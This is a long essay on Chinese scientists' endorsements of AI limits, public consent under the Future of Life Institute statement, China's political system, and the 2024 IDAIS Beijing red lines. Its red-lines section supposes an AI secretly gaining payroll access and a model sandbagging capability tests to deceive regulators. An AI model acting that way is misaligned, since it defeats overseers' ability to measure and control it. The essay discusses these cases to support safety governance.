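# Chinese scientists' endorsement of AI red lines as a partial substitute for public consent

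## The demand for public buy-in and the Chinese political system

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could go ahead safely and the public agreed to it. In a country with competitive elections, a free press and routine polling, one can at least imagine how the public might agree or refuse. China has no competitive national elections, and it is one of the two countries most likely to build such a system. Requiring public agreement therefore raises the question of what could count as agreement in China.

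Leading Chinese scientists have signed statements calling for limits on AI, and official Chinese documents describe loss of human control as a risk. This support from experts and officials might partly substitute for public consent, depending on what the proposal requires and what Chinese institutions can provide.

### The statement and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported its release for the Associated Press on 22 October 2025. The first signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the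 conservative commentator Glenn Beck, and some Chinese scientists also signed. The institute now counts more than 134,000 signatories.

Neither the statement nor its preamble specifies whose public must agree or how to measure agreement. "The public" might mean humanity as a whole, of which Chinese citizens are roughly a sixth. It might also mean the public of every country separately, or only that of the country whose laboratory is about to build the system. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the organising institute's account of the launch, cites a national poll in the United States in which 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. In the same text, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's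 executive director, complains that AI developers have never been "asking humanity if this is OK" and adds that the institute did ask, although it had asked only Americans.

The statement's vagueness drew immediate criticism. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the exchange. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that any detailed version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", since a worldwide ban would need a global body with the power to enforce it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, conceded that the statement was not a detailed policy proposal and said much work remained.

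Tegmark's comparison with child labour laws is a fair defence of the prohibition, but it helps less with the conditions for ending it. Child labour laws do not lapse if the public comes to accept child labour, so nobody has to certify that it has. A ban that ends when certain conditions are met needs someone to judge whether they have been met. The statement also requires public agreement only for lifting the ban, not for imposing it. A Chinese scientist who signs a call for limits therefore supports the ban for now but does not give permission to lift it later, so the signature does not count as the buy-in described in the second condition.

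The Chinese material also refers constantly to red lines and loss of control. A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should be allowed to have, whatever its benefits. A typical candidate would be an AI system copying itself onto other machines without permission. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Red lines are narrower than a ban on superintelligence, because a developer could respect all of them and still build steadily more capable systems.

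### Why China's agreement matters

A prohibition that only American companies observed would not prevent superintelligence for long. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the United States and China as the two main forces in developing and spreading frontier AI. China's best models trail the leading American ones by some months. They are also the strongest open-weight models available. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the models. Chinese companies promote this openness partly as a way to help cybersecurity teams. But a company cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded, so a Chinese decision to release a model also affects everyone else.

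Some of these companies are also pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

### The Party, the congress and the regulators

The Communist Party has governed China without interruption since 1949, and its leading role is central to how the political system works. The Party's seven-member Politburo Standing Committee sets policy for both Party and government, while the State Council, China's cabinet, runs the administration. Party and government issue joint documents on important matters. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, rather than the legislature, published joint guidance on AI. China Money Network's *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that the guidance provides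 for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, as well as wider use of AI in industry and faster breakthroughs in key technologies.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), is on paper the highest organ of state power. It has nearly 3,000 deputies, and the full body meets only briefly each year. Citizens vote directly only for township and county congresses. Three rounds of indirect elections follow: county congresses choose the deputies of city congresses, which choose those of provincial congresses, which choose those of the NPC. More than 900 million people took part in the local elections of 2016 and 2017, according to *China* (2021), a State Council Information Office white paper that is the government's main official account of the system. The office writes that the arrangement "enables the Party to turn its proposals into state policies" and to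 place its recommended candidates in state leadership posts by lawful procedure. China has eight smaller parties, all of which accept Communist leadership, and "no opposition parties".

Freedom House, an American organisation, judges the system more harshly. Its annual rating of political rights and civil liberties, *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), gives China 9 points out of 100. Freedom House reports that the Party vets all NPC candidates and that Party leaders choose the president and premier before the congress votes. The congress approved Xi Jinping's third term as president unanimously in 2023. Even at the bottom tier, where the law lets anyone with ten supporters' signatures run for a county congress, officials often keep independents off the ballot through harassment, fraud or detention. The South China Morning Post reported that 14 independents tried and failed to stand in Beijing.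 It also reported that a student representative told a student in Nanjing that he need not attend the vote. The student suspected that somebody had cast his ballot for him.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), one of two bodies below this level that matter for AI, is the main internet and AI regulator, and companies must obey its rules. In April 2026 it introduced measures on AI services that imitate human personality for sustained emotional interaction. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that two of the country's most popular AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, announced that they would switch off their customised agents by 15 July, when the measures took effect. Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026) records that some users complained on the social network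 Weibo about losing long-term companions. The complaints are a small example of Chinese users objecting openly to a consequence of AI policy.

The other body, TC260, is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Its guidance, most importantly the AI Safety Governance Framework, is not binding. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government presented the framework's third version in Jinan in September 2026. A warning in the framework about loss of control shows what official experts consider dangerous, but it does not legally restrict companies.

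### How citizens can be heard

Ordinary people have ways to reach the state, and some are heavily used. Legislators publish draft laws for public comment, and government departments post draft decisions online with explanatory notes. China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026) reports that the internet regulator released a draft regulation on protecting minors online in September 2026. Citizens can also file petitions over the internet, write to a mayor's mailbox, call the municipal 12345 hotlines, or post on the "Message Board for Leaders", a national website where officials answer requests and grievances. The message board opened in 2006 and had handled nearly 2.8 million of these by late 2021, according to the State Council Information Office. That is about one message for every 500 people over 15 years, in a population of 1.4 billion.

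The office's best example of comment changing policy is the 14th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2021 to 2025. The Party's drafting group received about a million online messages and condensed them into a little over 1,000 suggestions. Together with the other consultations, this led to 366 changes to the draft, reflecting 546 opinions and suggestions. A Central Committee document included a village official's idea about mutual aid for the elderly. The law on food waste included proposals from restaurant owners in the city of Yiwu.

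This consultation has value, because a government that reads a million messages learns things it would never learn from an election, such as what small restaurants can afford to do about leftovers. But the drafting group chose what to ask and which answers to accept, and the final decision on government policy follows "democratic centralism", the Leninist rule that members may debate a question until the leadership has decided it and must then accept the decision. A citizen could write to the message board asking for a ban on superintelligence, and an official might reply, but the citizen cannot use any of these channels to stop a project that the leadership wants.

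### Whole-process people's democracy

The Party maintains that this system is democratic and calls it "whole-process people's democracy". In *Democracy with Chinese Adjectives*, the political scientist Wang traces the phrase to Xi's visit to a consultation centre in Shanghai in November 2019. The NPC wrote "whole-process democracy" into its organic law in March 2021, and Xi added "people's" that July. The white paper followed in December, days before an American-led Summit for Democracy to which China was not invited. The Party continued to promote the doctrine after the summit. *Steadfastly Implementing Whole-Process People's Democracy* (Shi, 2024), an article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, lists it among seven key areas of the Party's 2024 reform programme.

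The argument is that voting is one part of democracy, alongside consultation, decision-making, management and oversight, and that people who take part only on polling day do not govern themselves. It holds that a system should be judged by whether it solves people's problems. Since the Party consults throughout and delivers results, the argument goes, its decisions express the people's will, and outsiders have no standing to say otherwise. Wang describes this as a shift from "input" legitimacy, which comes from how rulers gain power, to "output" legitimacy, which comes from what they achieve with it. Decoding China, an online dictionary of Party vocabulary, similarly finds that the Party bases its claim to rule mainly on order, prosperity and security.

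The official account is right about a weakness of elections, the usual alternative. They bundle hundreds of issues, so a vote for a party is a poor record of what the voter thinks about any particular technology. The Future of Life Institute itself had to commission a poll to find out. A serious public consultation on superintelligence, in China or elsewhere, might come closer to asking people about it than a general election would.

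The standard objection is that officials are free to ignore what they hear in consultations if the public cannot remove them. Freedom House calls the Party "not accountable to voters" and reports that Chinese citizens go to prison for critical or satirical posts, which bears on every channel of comment and on opinion polls. Wang, who is more sympathetic to Chinese experiments with participation, worries that the slogan may make the system more "whole-process" but no more democratic, and that local officials may treat it as a licence to play down elections. The Chinese public does sometimes refuse. Freedom House counts more local protests in 2025 than the year before, despite police repression, but people protest outside the institutions and at their own risk.

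The objection seems stronger on buy-in. Kokotajlo, in the exchange that thezvi collected, remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company had to win the public over to advanced AI or people would get angry and "not let us build it". Public agreement is a useful condition because people might withhold it. If the Chinese leadership decided to build superintelligence after seminars with scientists and a round of online comments, the decision would, on the official account, already express the people's will, so China would satisfy the second condition whenever its leaders chose to. On Freedom House's view, no existing Chinese institution can supply public buy-in, and anyone applying the statement strictly would have to keep the prohibition until China's political system changed, or lift it without counting the views of a sixth of humanity.

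## What public consent does, and what experts or officials could do in its place

Read strictly, the Statement on Superintelligence asks for something that China's institutions cannot supply. But public consent does several different jobs, and a substitute that fails at most of them might still manage one or two. A government that asks its people about a dangerous technology, and hears yes, gets five things:

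- Authorisation: a right to take the decision, which it may have lacked before.
- Information about what people want.
- A limit on its own conduct, because people who gave permission can take it back.
- Compliance, since people more readily obey a rule they agreed to.
- Reassurance for other countries, which can see that the policy has support at home and will probably last.

### Authorising the decision

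In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher Estlund (2009) argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Skill gives the patient a good reason to agree, but a skilled surgeon who operates on someone who has refused is still doing wrong. An ancient argument draws a different lesson from medicine. It holds that because nobody would put a medical emergency to a vote, political decisions where lives are at stake should also be left to those who know best.

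Most citizens have never consented to the government that rules them, so governments need some other basis for their authority, and expertise is an obvious candidate. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique in the journal *Res Publica*, sets out the argument that political questions have true answers, that only a small elite knows them, and that those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more power.

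Estlund's clearest case is religion. Even if Catholics are right about God and therefore about what the law should be, atheists would still have good grounds to object if Catholics coerced them on that basis, because atheists can reasonably doubt that Catholics are right. Estlund concludes that a claim to expertise justifies power only if it is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, meaning roughly every view that is neither crazy nor vicious. He doubts that any division of citizens into experts and non-experts would meet this condition.

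AI scientists would pass Estlund's test on some questions, because most reasonable people would accept that they know more about whether engineers can keep a given system under control. But computer scientists have no special standing on whether to accept the remaining risk in exchange for new medicines, or whether to live alongside machines that outdo people at everything. Some of the scientists also make their living from the research. Estlund would not need to show that this distorts their judgement, only that a reasonable citizen could suspect it.

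Estlund does not value majority rule for its own sake. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he agrees with Caplan that a majority bosses people too, and says that some bosses are legitimate. He argues that democracy must owe part of its authority to some tendency to get things right, because tossing a coin would be a perfectly fair way to make laws and nobody would accept it. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, because trials tend to reach correct verdicts and people of very different views can see that they do. A commission of Chinese scientists might well be right more often than a jury, but people outside the commission would still need to accept it as the proper body to decide.

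Estlund's idea of normative consent could also help the expert side. He thinks that if it would be morally wrong to refuse a just authority when asked to accept it, you are bound as though you had accepted, even if nobody asked. One could argue that it would be wrong to refuse a limit that protects everybody from extinction, so nobody needs to be asked about it. But Estlund confines the idea to authority, meaning a duty to obey, and says it does not extend to coercion or other invasive acts. Normative consent might therefore oblige a Chinese laboratory to respect a ban, but it would not permit anyone to expose the rest of the population to superintelligence.

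In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan's answer to the charge that it is a fallacy to treat expertise as sufficient for power over others. Brennan replies that uninformed and irrational voters also have power over others, and he thinks they should lose it. That may justify restricting the electorate, but it does little to justify letting the few scientists who signed the red lines stand in for the public. Even if China excluded its uninformed citizens, it would still have a great many informed ones to ask.

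*Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (Landa and Pevnick, 2019) argues that representative government is a kind of expert rule, because voters hand decisions to a small group whom they expect to judge better than they would themselves. On this view, Americans too would agree to superintelligence through a better-informed few, but they would have chosen those few and could replace them. In her influential 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin treated authorisation and accountability as the two dimensions of formal representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. A scientist who signs a statement has neither authorisation from the public nor accountability to it. Chinese officials have weak authorisation through a chain of indirect elections, though the Party vets the candidates.

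Consent also removes people's grounds for complaining later. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, cites the Roman maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, which means that people cannot claim damages for something they consented to. A scientist who signs a statement of red lines can waive his own right to complain, but not other people's.

### Bell's case for able officials

The political theorist Daniel Bell would say that this debate assumes too much about voting. In HuffPost's *Political Meritocracy Is a Good Thing (Part 1)*, he defines political meritocracy as a system designed to select leaders of above-average ability and virtue. In ChinaFile's *Is There a China Model?*, he argues that the case for democracy is strong in small communities, where people can follow the issues and know the character of the candidates. At higher levels of government in a huge country,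 he argues, issues are more complex and mistakes do more harm. He therefore recommends democracy at the bottom level of government, experiments in the middle and meritocracy at the top.

If Bell's argument for political meritocracy holds for any decision, it should hold for whether to build superintelligence, because few decisions are as complex and a mistake could do enormous harm. However, his argument supports leaving the decision to officials, not scientists. Tongdong Bai, reviewing *The China Model* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that Bell distinguishes political meritocracy from giving experts narrow jobs inside a democracy. Bell's leaders earn general power by showing general political judgement, whereas a professor of machine learning has shown expertise in a technical field.

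Critics doubt that China's leaders have shown this ability either. ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model*, a hostile review of Bell's book, says the book "is not an account of the real China". Bell conceded part of this at a debate reported in Asia Society's *The China Model*, where he admitted that the ideal remains very theoretical. An argument for rule by the most able does not show a foreign government how well the present Politburo can judge AI.

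Bell's view of legitimacy matters more here. His chapter *What's Wrong with Political Meritocracy* discusses three weaknesses of the system. He thinks independent supervision and moral education can address corruption, and that opening the ruling party to diverse social groups can keep its hierarchy from becoming rigid. He sees no similar fix within the system for legitimacy, and says people need more opportunities to take part. Another chapter, *Three Models of Democratic Meritocracy*, ends by considering a referendum. So meritocracy's best-known defender does not think good leaders make public agreement unnecessary. He argues against choosing top leaders by vote, and a meritocratic government that fully accepted his argument could still ask its people about one technology.

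### Finding out what people want

Pitkin thought that representing people meant acting in their interest and responding to them. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objects that she took the people for granted, as if anyone could easily tell what they want. He treats representation as a claim that a maker offers to an audience. The maker puts forward a subject, who stands for an object. The object is the maker's portrayal of a real thing (the referent). In Britain's 2005 election, Michael Howard, the Conservative leader, portrayed the British people as deeply concerned about immigration, and a large part of the audience did not accept this.

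A Chinese computer scientist who signs a statement on AI risk may not be claiming to represent anyone else. Often someone else makes that claim. If a Western campaigner tells the US Congress that "China" wants limits and points to the signature, the campaigner is the maker of the claim, the scientist is its subject, and a cautious Chinese nation is its object. The referent is 1.4 billion people, most of whom have never heard of the statement. Saward says that the people portrayed can always "read back" a claim and challenge the speaker's right to say what they want. British voters did so at the ballot box, but Chinese citizens have fewer safe ways to do it, and Saward warns that a claim can silence people by taking over their voice. His later work, outlined in *Making Representations*, allows a claim some democratic legitimacy if the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions.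 It is hard to see how acceptance by people who are not free to object could meet those conditions.

In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Montanaro distinguishes the people someone claims to represent from the people who can authorise that person and hold them to account. The singer Bono claims to speak for Africans affected by poverty and disease, but the people who can hold him to account are the more than seven million members of his organisation, ONE. When the two groups differ, Montanaro thinks the representative may still do good, but not in a recognisably democratic way. A Chinese scientist who spoke for the Chinese public would be in Bono's position or a weaker one, because the scientist would answer to an employer and the authorities.

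Montanaro's account is more favorable to the scientists than a plain demand for elections would be. She sees self-appointed representatives as most valuable where people have little political weight of their own. If no voter can raise the danger of losing control of AI, a respected scientist who raises it with a minister at least brings the public's interest in survival to the government's attention. People can benefit from this advocacy without having requested it, but it provides very little evidence of what they want.

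Officials can find that out if they ask. In *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, He and Warren (2017) argue that an authoritarian government can have deliberation, meaning influence through persuasion, without democracy, which gives the people affected by a decision some power over it. They found that many Chinese local governments do. In 2005 the city of Wenling held a Deliberative Poll in which a nearly random sample of residents discussed options for the city's budget. The city of Haining set up a pool of a hundred jurors for disputes over petitions, forty of them ordinary citizens, and had to publish the jurors' votes on the spot.

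Such a poll on superintelligence could show what informed Chinese citizens think more clearly than any number of endorsements by scientists, and probably more clearly than an American election. But He and Warren also find that political elites choose the subject and venue, and keep most deliberation to local matters. These matters, such as budgets and compensation for land, are very different from a strategic technology. An official who endorses a limit without consulting anyone provides no information about what the public thinks.

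### Limits, compliance and results

The public can withdraw its consent, and neither scientists nor officials have a good substitute for that threat. Scientists can protest or refuse to work on a project, but they cannot dismiss the minister who ordered it, and officials would be holding themselves to account.

The Party answers, in its doctrine of whole-process people's democracy, that results are what count. Scharpf drew the distinction between input and output legitimacy that Wang applied to the Party. He ties input legitimacy to what citizens want, and output legitimacy to serving the common interest and solving problems that individuals cannot solve alone. He has since written that he would put output first, because solving such problems is the basic reason for having rulers. Preventing a catastrophe that no single company can prevent is such a problem, so an official ban on superintelligence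 would have a respectable claim to output legitimacy even if nobody had voted on it.

But output legitimacy, as Scharpf describes it, requires both good results and arrangements that stop rulers from using power for themselves, such as individual rights, independent courts and some accountability to the electorate. Citizens can also judge a government's record on growth or housing year by year and adjust their trust, but they would have no record to judge before a decision to build superintelligence, and afterwards may be too late.

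Consultation can weaken leaders' responsibility for a decision. He and Warren observe that Chinese leaders have learned the difference between "I decide" and "we decide", because when they share a hard decision they also share the blame. Leaders could use a panel of eminent scientists to spread blame in the same way.

Experts could do most to replace public consent in securing compliance. Scharpf connects legitimacy with people's willingness to refrain from disobedience and violent protest. A ban on superintelligence requires few people to refrain, because only organisations with enormous computing power could break it. Their senior researchers are often colleagues or former students of the scientists who sign statements, and if those researchers think the ban is sensible, the state has less policing to do. Officials can manage the rest by ordinary regulation, as they did when new rules led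 ByteDance and Alibaba to announce the end of their customised agents. Baogang He and Mark Warren argue that deliberation yields usable legitimacy only if it includes those whose cooperation the state needs and they believe they have had influence. For a ban, the cooperation of a few hundred researchers and executives might be enough. It would not be enough for building superintelligence, which would upset the working lives of nearly everyone.

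### Reassuring other countries

Scharpf illustrates a limit of national consent with an example from the 1990s. When the German central bank set interest rates, it could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised its decision and nobody would have. Superintelligence would affect people abroad far more. Even if Chinese voters approved building it in a free and fair referendum, they could not consent for the French. A signatory of the Statement similarly argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

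Public consent at home can give foreigners some confidence that a policy will last. In China, official commitment probably matters more for this than public opinion, since officials make the decision. Scientists' signatures are useful as evidence of that commitment because, as He and Warren describe, the authorities set the bounds of permissible discussion. A prominent scientist's signature on a foreign statement suggests at least that the authorities did not stop it. They might have allowed it because they are committed to a limit, or because the statement committed them to little and made a good impression abroad.

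An example with invented numbers shows how much a leading scientist's signature should change a foreign government's estimate of the Chinese state's commitment to a limit. Suppose the foreign government thinks there is a 30% chance that the state is committed and a 70% chance that it merely tolerates talk. Suppose too that the scientist would sign with probability 0.9 if the state is committed and 0.6 if it merely tolerates talk. In a hundred such situations, the state would be committed in 30, and the scientist would sign in 27 of those. The scientist would also sign in 42 of the other 70. The state is therefore committed in 27 of the 69 cases where the scientist signs, so the foreign government should raise its estimate from 30% to about 39%.

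A signature raises the estimate by only nine percentage points because a committed scientist is only one and a half times as likely to sign as a tolerant one. A missing signature would be more informative: the scientist fails to sign in 3 of the committed cases and 28 of the tolerant ones, so the estimate should fall to 3/31, just under 10%.

Additional signatures would add little evidence if they were not independent. A single decision by the authorities could let three scientists sign, and the second and third signatures would then add almost nothing. If the three did sign independently, each with these probabilities, the estimate would rise to about 59%. A signature is much stronger evidence when a merely tolerant state would usually prevent it. If the probability of signing under such a state were 0.1 instead of 0.6, one signature would raise the estimate to about 79%. A statement that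 named a particular Chinese company or state programme might meet this condition, but a general call for safety probably would not.

All these figures concern the state's commitment and don't show what the Chinese public thinks, since whether a scientist signs hardly depends on public opinion. A signature does show that the scientist shares the worry, which is useful in itself. According to the preamble, which thezvi reprints, the Statement is meant to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Chinese signatures make it harder for people elsewhere to claim that Chinese scientists see no danger.

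### Endorsing a limit and agreeing to lift it

The reason why a signature on a call for limits gives no permission to end them goes beyond the wording of the Statement, and it can be put as an argument:

1. Exposing people to a serious new danger requires their agreement. Leaving them as they are does not.
2. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a serious new danger.
3. A prohibition would leave people as they are.
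4. So lifting the prohibition requires an agreement that imposing it did not.
5. Scientists who endorse the prohibition support leaving people as they are. They have not agreed to the danger, for themselves or for anyone else.

If this is right, expert endorsement could be good enough for a ban and useless for ending one.

The argument is weakest where it claims that a prohibition leaves people as they are. According to the Statement's preamble, AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The ban would still allow such tools, but superintelligence might cure diseases that they cannot. A patient who died waiting for such a cure would have lost something because of the prohibition, and she would not have been asked for her consent either.

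Her complaint is real, but I would give it less weight than that of someone exposed to a new danger without being asked. A drug regulator may keep an untested medicine off the market without consulting every patient who might gain from it, but a doctor may not inject a patient with it without asking. Wrongly banning a technology is also easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. A government can lift a mistaken ban the following year, with the loss of a year's benefits, though that is no comfort to those who died in the meantime. If a superintelligent system has escaped human control, there may be nobody left who can correct the mistake.

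A ban also coerces people, since it stops researchers from doing work they want to do, and enforcing it might mean inspecting data centres. On Estlund's view, coercion always needs a justification that reasonable people can accept, so scientists' expertise alone cannot authorise even a ban. But the justification for a ban is easier to accept than one for permission to build, because it requires only that the scientists who signed are competent and badly worried, while permission would depend on their being right.

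Rivalry between countries is a bigger problem for the argument. If China banned superintelligence while American companies kept working on it, Chinese citizens would face the same danger from an American system, with less chance of influencing it, so the ban would not leave them as they were. Some might reasonably prefer that China build its own. The argument fully works only for a ban that binds every country able to build superintelligence.

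The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, offers another reason to see the ban as less of a burden. He says the Statement is not a ban in the usual sense and merely requires adequate safety measures for a technology that could cause extinction. That describes the condition that scientists agree superintelligence is safe, but it leaves out the condition that the public consent. If everyone agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still said no, the prohibition would stay, and it would then be a ban in the usual sense.

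### Whether scientists can satisfy both conditions

The Statement already gives scientists a say of their own. This leads to a further argument against letting them speak for the public:

1. The prohibition stays until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.
2. Requiring both adds protection only if the public can refuse when the scientists have accepted.
3. If the scientists' acceptance counted as the public's, the public could not refuse in that case.
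4. So the public's condition would add nothing, and one safeguard would be left where there had been two.

The loss would matter because the conditions address different questions. Scientists are to judge whether a system will be safe and controllable. A perfectly controllable superintelligence might still put most people out of work, or give whoever controls it power over everybody else, and the Statement's preamble lists economic obsolescence and lost freedom as concerns alongside extinction. Yoshua Bengio, in the remarks Hardin collects, likewise asks for both scientific work on systems that cannot harm people and a much stronger say for the public.

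Public consent and expert agreement are only partly independent safeguards, because the public often follows experts on technical subjects. If scientists everywhere announced that superintelligence was safe, many people would believe them. But a public that usually follows expert advice can still refuse it when the advice concerns its own livelihood, and the consent condition exists to allow for that occasional refusal.

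Treating Chinese scientists as a stand-in for the Chinese public would probably add no check beyond the requirement of a broad scientific consensus. It might seem to add one if American and European researchers reached a consensus and Chinese researchers held out, since China would gain a veto it might otherwise lack, which would favor caution. But a consensus without China's leading researchers would hardly count as broad, so they could probably already keep that requirement from being met. If they agreed with their Western colleagues, counting them again as the Chinese public would add no check.

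Scientists could avoid the double counting by reporting what the public thinks instead of giving their own view, for example by presenting a well-run survey. The survey would then be the evidence of public buy-in, and anyone competent could present it.

The argument does not apply to officials in this form, because the Statement sets no separate condition for them. Officials raise a different problem, because a Chinese project to build superintelligence would need their approval or at least their tolerance. If their word counted as the public's, they would be giving the public's consent to a project they had themselves allowed. Adding the scientists' signatures would not necessarily provide an independent check, because the same authorities influence which scientists can speak publicly and about what.

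## The Beijing red lines of March 2024 and the other dialogue statements

Thirteen people who work in China and twelve from abroad signed a list of AI red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Chinese and Western scientists have met in this series since 2023 to discuss catastrophic risks from AI, and participants have issued a joint statement after each of the five meetings so far. If Chinese experts' support for limits can partly substitute for public consent, it matters exactly which limits they supported.

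### The meeting

Four people convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the search company Baidu. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, hosted the Beijing meeting.

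FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes two days of talks at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. On the first day, the participants discussed research plans and possible rules for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and agreed on the statement. FAR.AI lists Geoffrey Hinton among them, but he probably joined remotely, since *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 as apparently his first to China.

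On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. According to FAR.AI, they also discussed existential risk and the need for countries to cooperate, and "officials expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". FAR.AI does not name the officials or their ministries.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes. The signatories described their list of red lines as incomplete and promised to add to it at later meetings. Each red line is one or two sentences long.

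The rule on autonomous replication or improvement forbids any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the rule restricts capability, a developer would break it by building a model that could copy itself to an outside server and run there, even if the model had never tried. A laboratory could test for this by giving the model the task inside a sealed network.

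"Explicit human approval" is harder to interpret, because the signatories did not specify which human must approve. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and tells it to spread has explicitly approved the copying. It is also unclear how much one approval covers. The rule requires both approval and assistance, so if an engineer tells a team of AI agents to spend a month improving the next model, and they do so without further help, the engineer has approved the work but hardly assisted it. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement. On a strict reading, the company's plan for a self-training model would cross the red line unless people still did some of the work.

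Under the red line on power seeking, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". This restricts what a system does, not what it is able to do. An AI agent that looks after a company's servers would cross the line if it secretly gave itself access to the payroll. But a system can also gain power or influence by doing its job well, as when an agent invests its owner's money profitably and so has more to invest, or when millions of people find a chatbot useful. The signatories gave no standard for when such a gain is undue and named nobody to decide. The rule also covers only power that an AI system gains for itself, so a government or company could use an obedient system to dominate everyone else without breaking it. That may be what many people would most fear from superintelligence.

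The rule on weapons forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or that violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. To test for a substantial increase, researchers could compare how far one group gets on a relevant task with an AI model and how far another gets with only the internet. They would still have to decide how large a difference counts as substantial. "Actors" presumably includes governments, in which case the rule would stop a nuclear power from using AI that substantially helped its own weapons designers. Officials in Beijing and Washington probably would not accept that.

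Under the rule on cyberattacks, no system should be able to autonomously carry out an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A system that could find its own way into a bank and move the money after a single instruction would violate the rule, but a model that only wrote attack code for a human hacker would not. The signatories did not say how much money counts as serious. A strict ban on the ability would also remove some of the best defensive tools, because a bank's security team needs much the same skills to find weaknesses as a thief needs to exploit them.

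The deception rule forbids only a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. It does not cover lies to ordinary users or occasional deception. A model would cross the line if it could recognise every test of its hacking skills and deliberately fail. The other rules depend on this one, because inspectors learn little from testing a system that can hide its abilities. It is also the hardest rule to check, because a system that deceived its testers perfectly would appear to comply.

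Some vagueness was probably unavoidable in a short text that scientists from rival countries agreed on in two days, and they called for work to make the lines testable. But the vagueness limits what a signature shows, because two people can both oppose an "undue" increase in power and still disagree about every actual case.

The rule on self-improvement does not rule out superintelligence, because a company could let its system keep improving itself indefinitely as long as staff approved and assisted each improvement. The only approval any of the rules requires is from a human, and the rules don't specify who.

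### How the signatories wanted to enforce them

Bengio said in remarks carried by Today in the Markets, a financial news site, that governments would have to impose the red lines. The signatories wanted every country to begin immediately by registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, so that governments would know about the most advanced systems on their territory and could restrict dangerous ones. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and a country whose requirements failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. New international institutions would eventually govern artificial general intelligence and share its benefits.

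Losing market access would hurt a country that wanted to export AI products, but it would be a weaker threat to a government that wanted a powerful system for its own army or intelligence services. The signatories also did not say who would carry out the audit, which would be a delicate question for both China and the United States.

The Beijing signatories made a more radical demand of developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a red line. Six months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), participants conceded that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist. Together, these positions come close to the first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, that scientists agree the work can go ahead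 safely. A regulator who took the burden of proof seriously might have had to stop much of the most advanced development. The Beijing signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

### Who signed in Beijing

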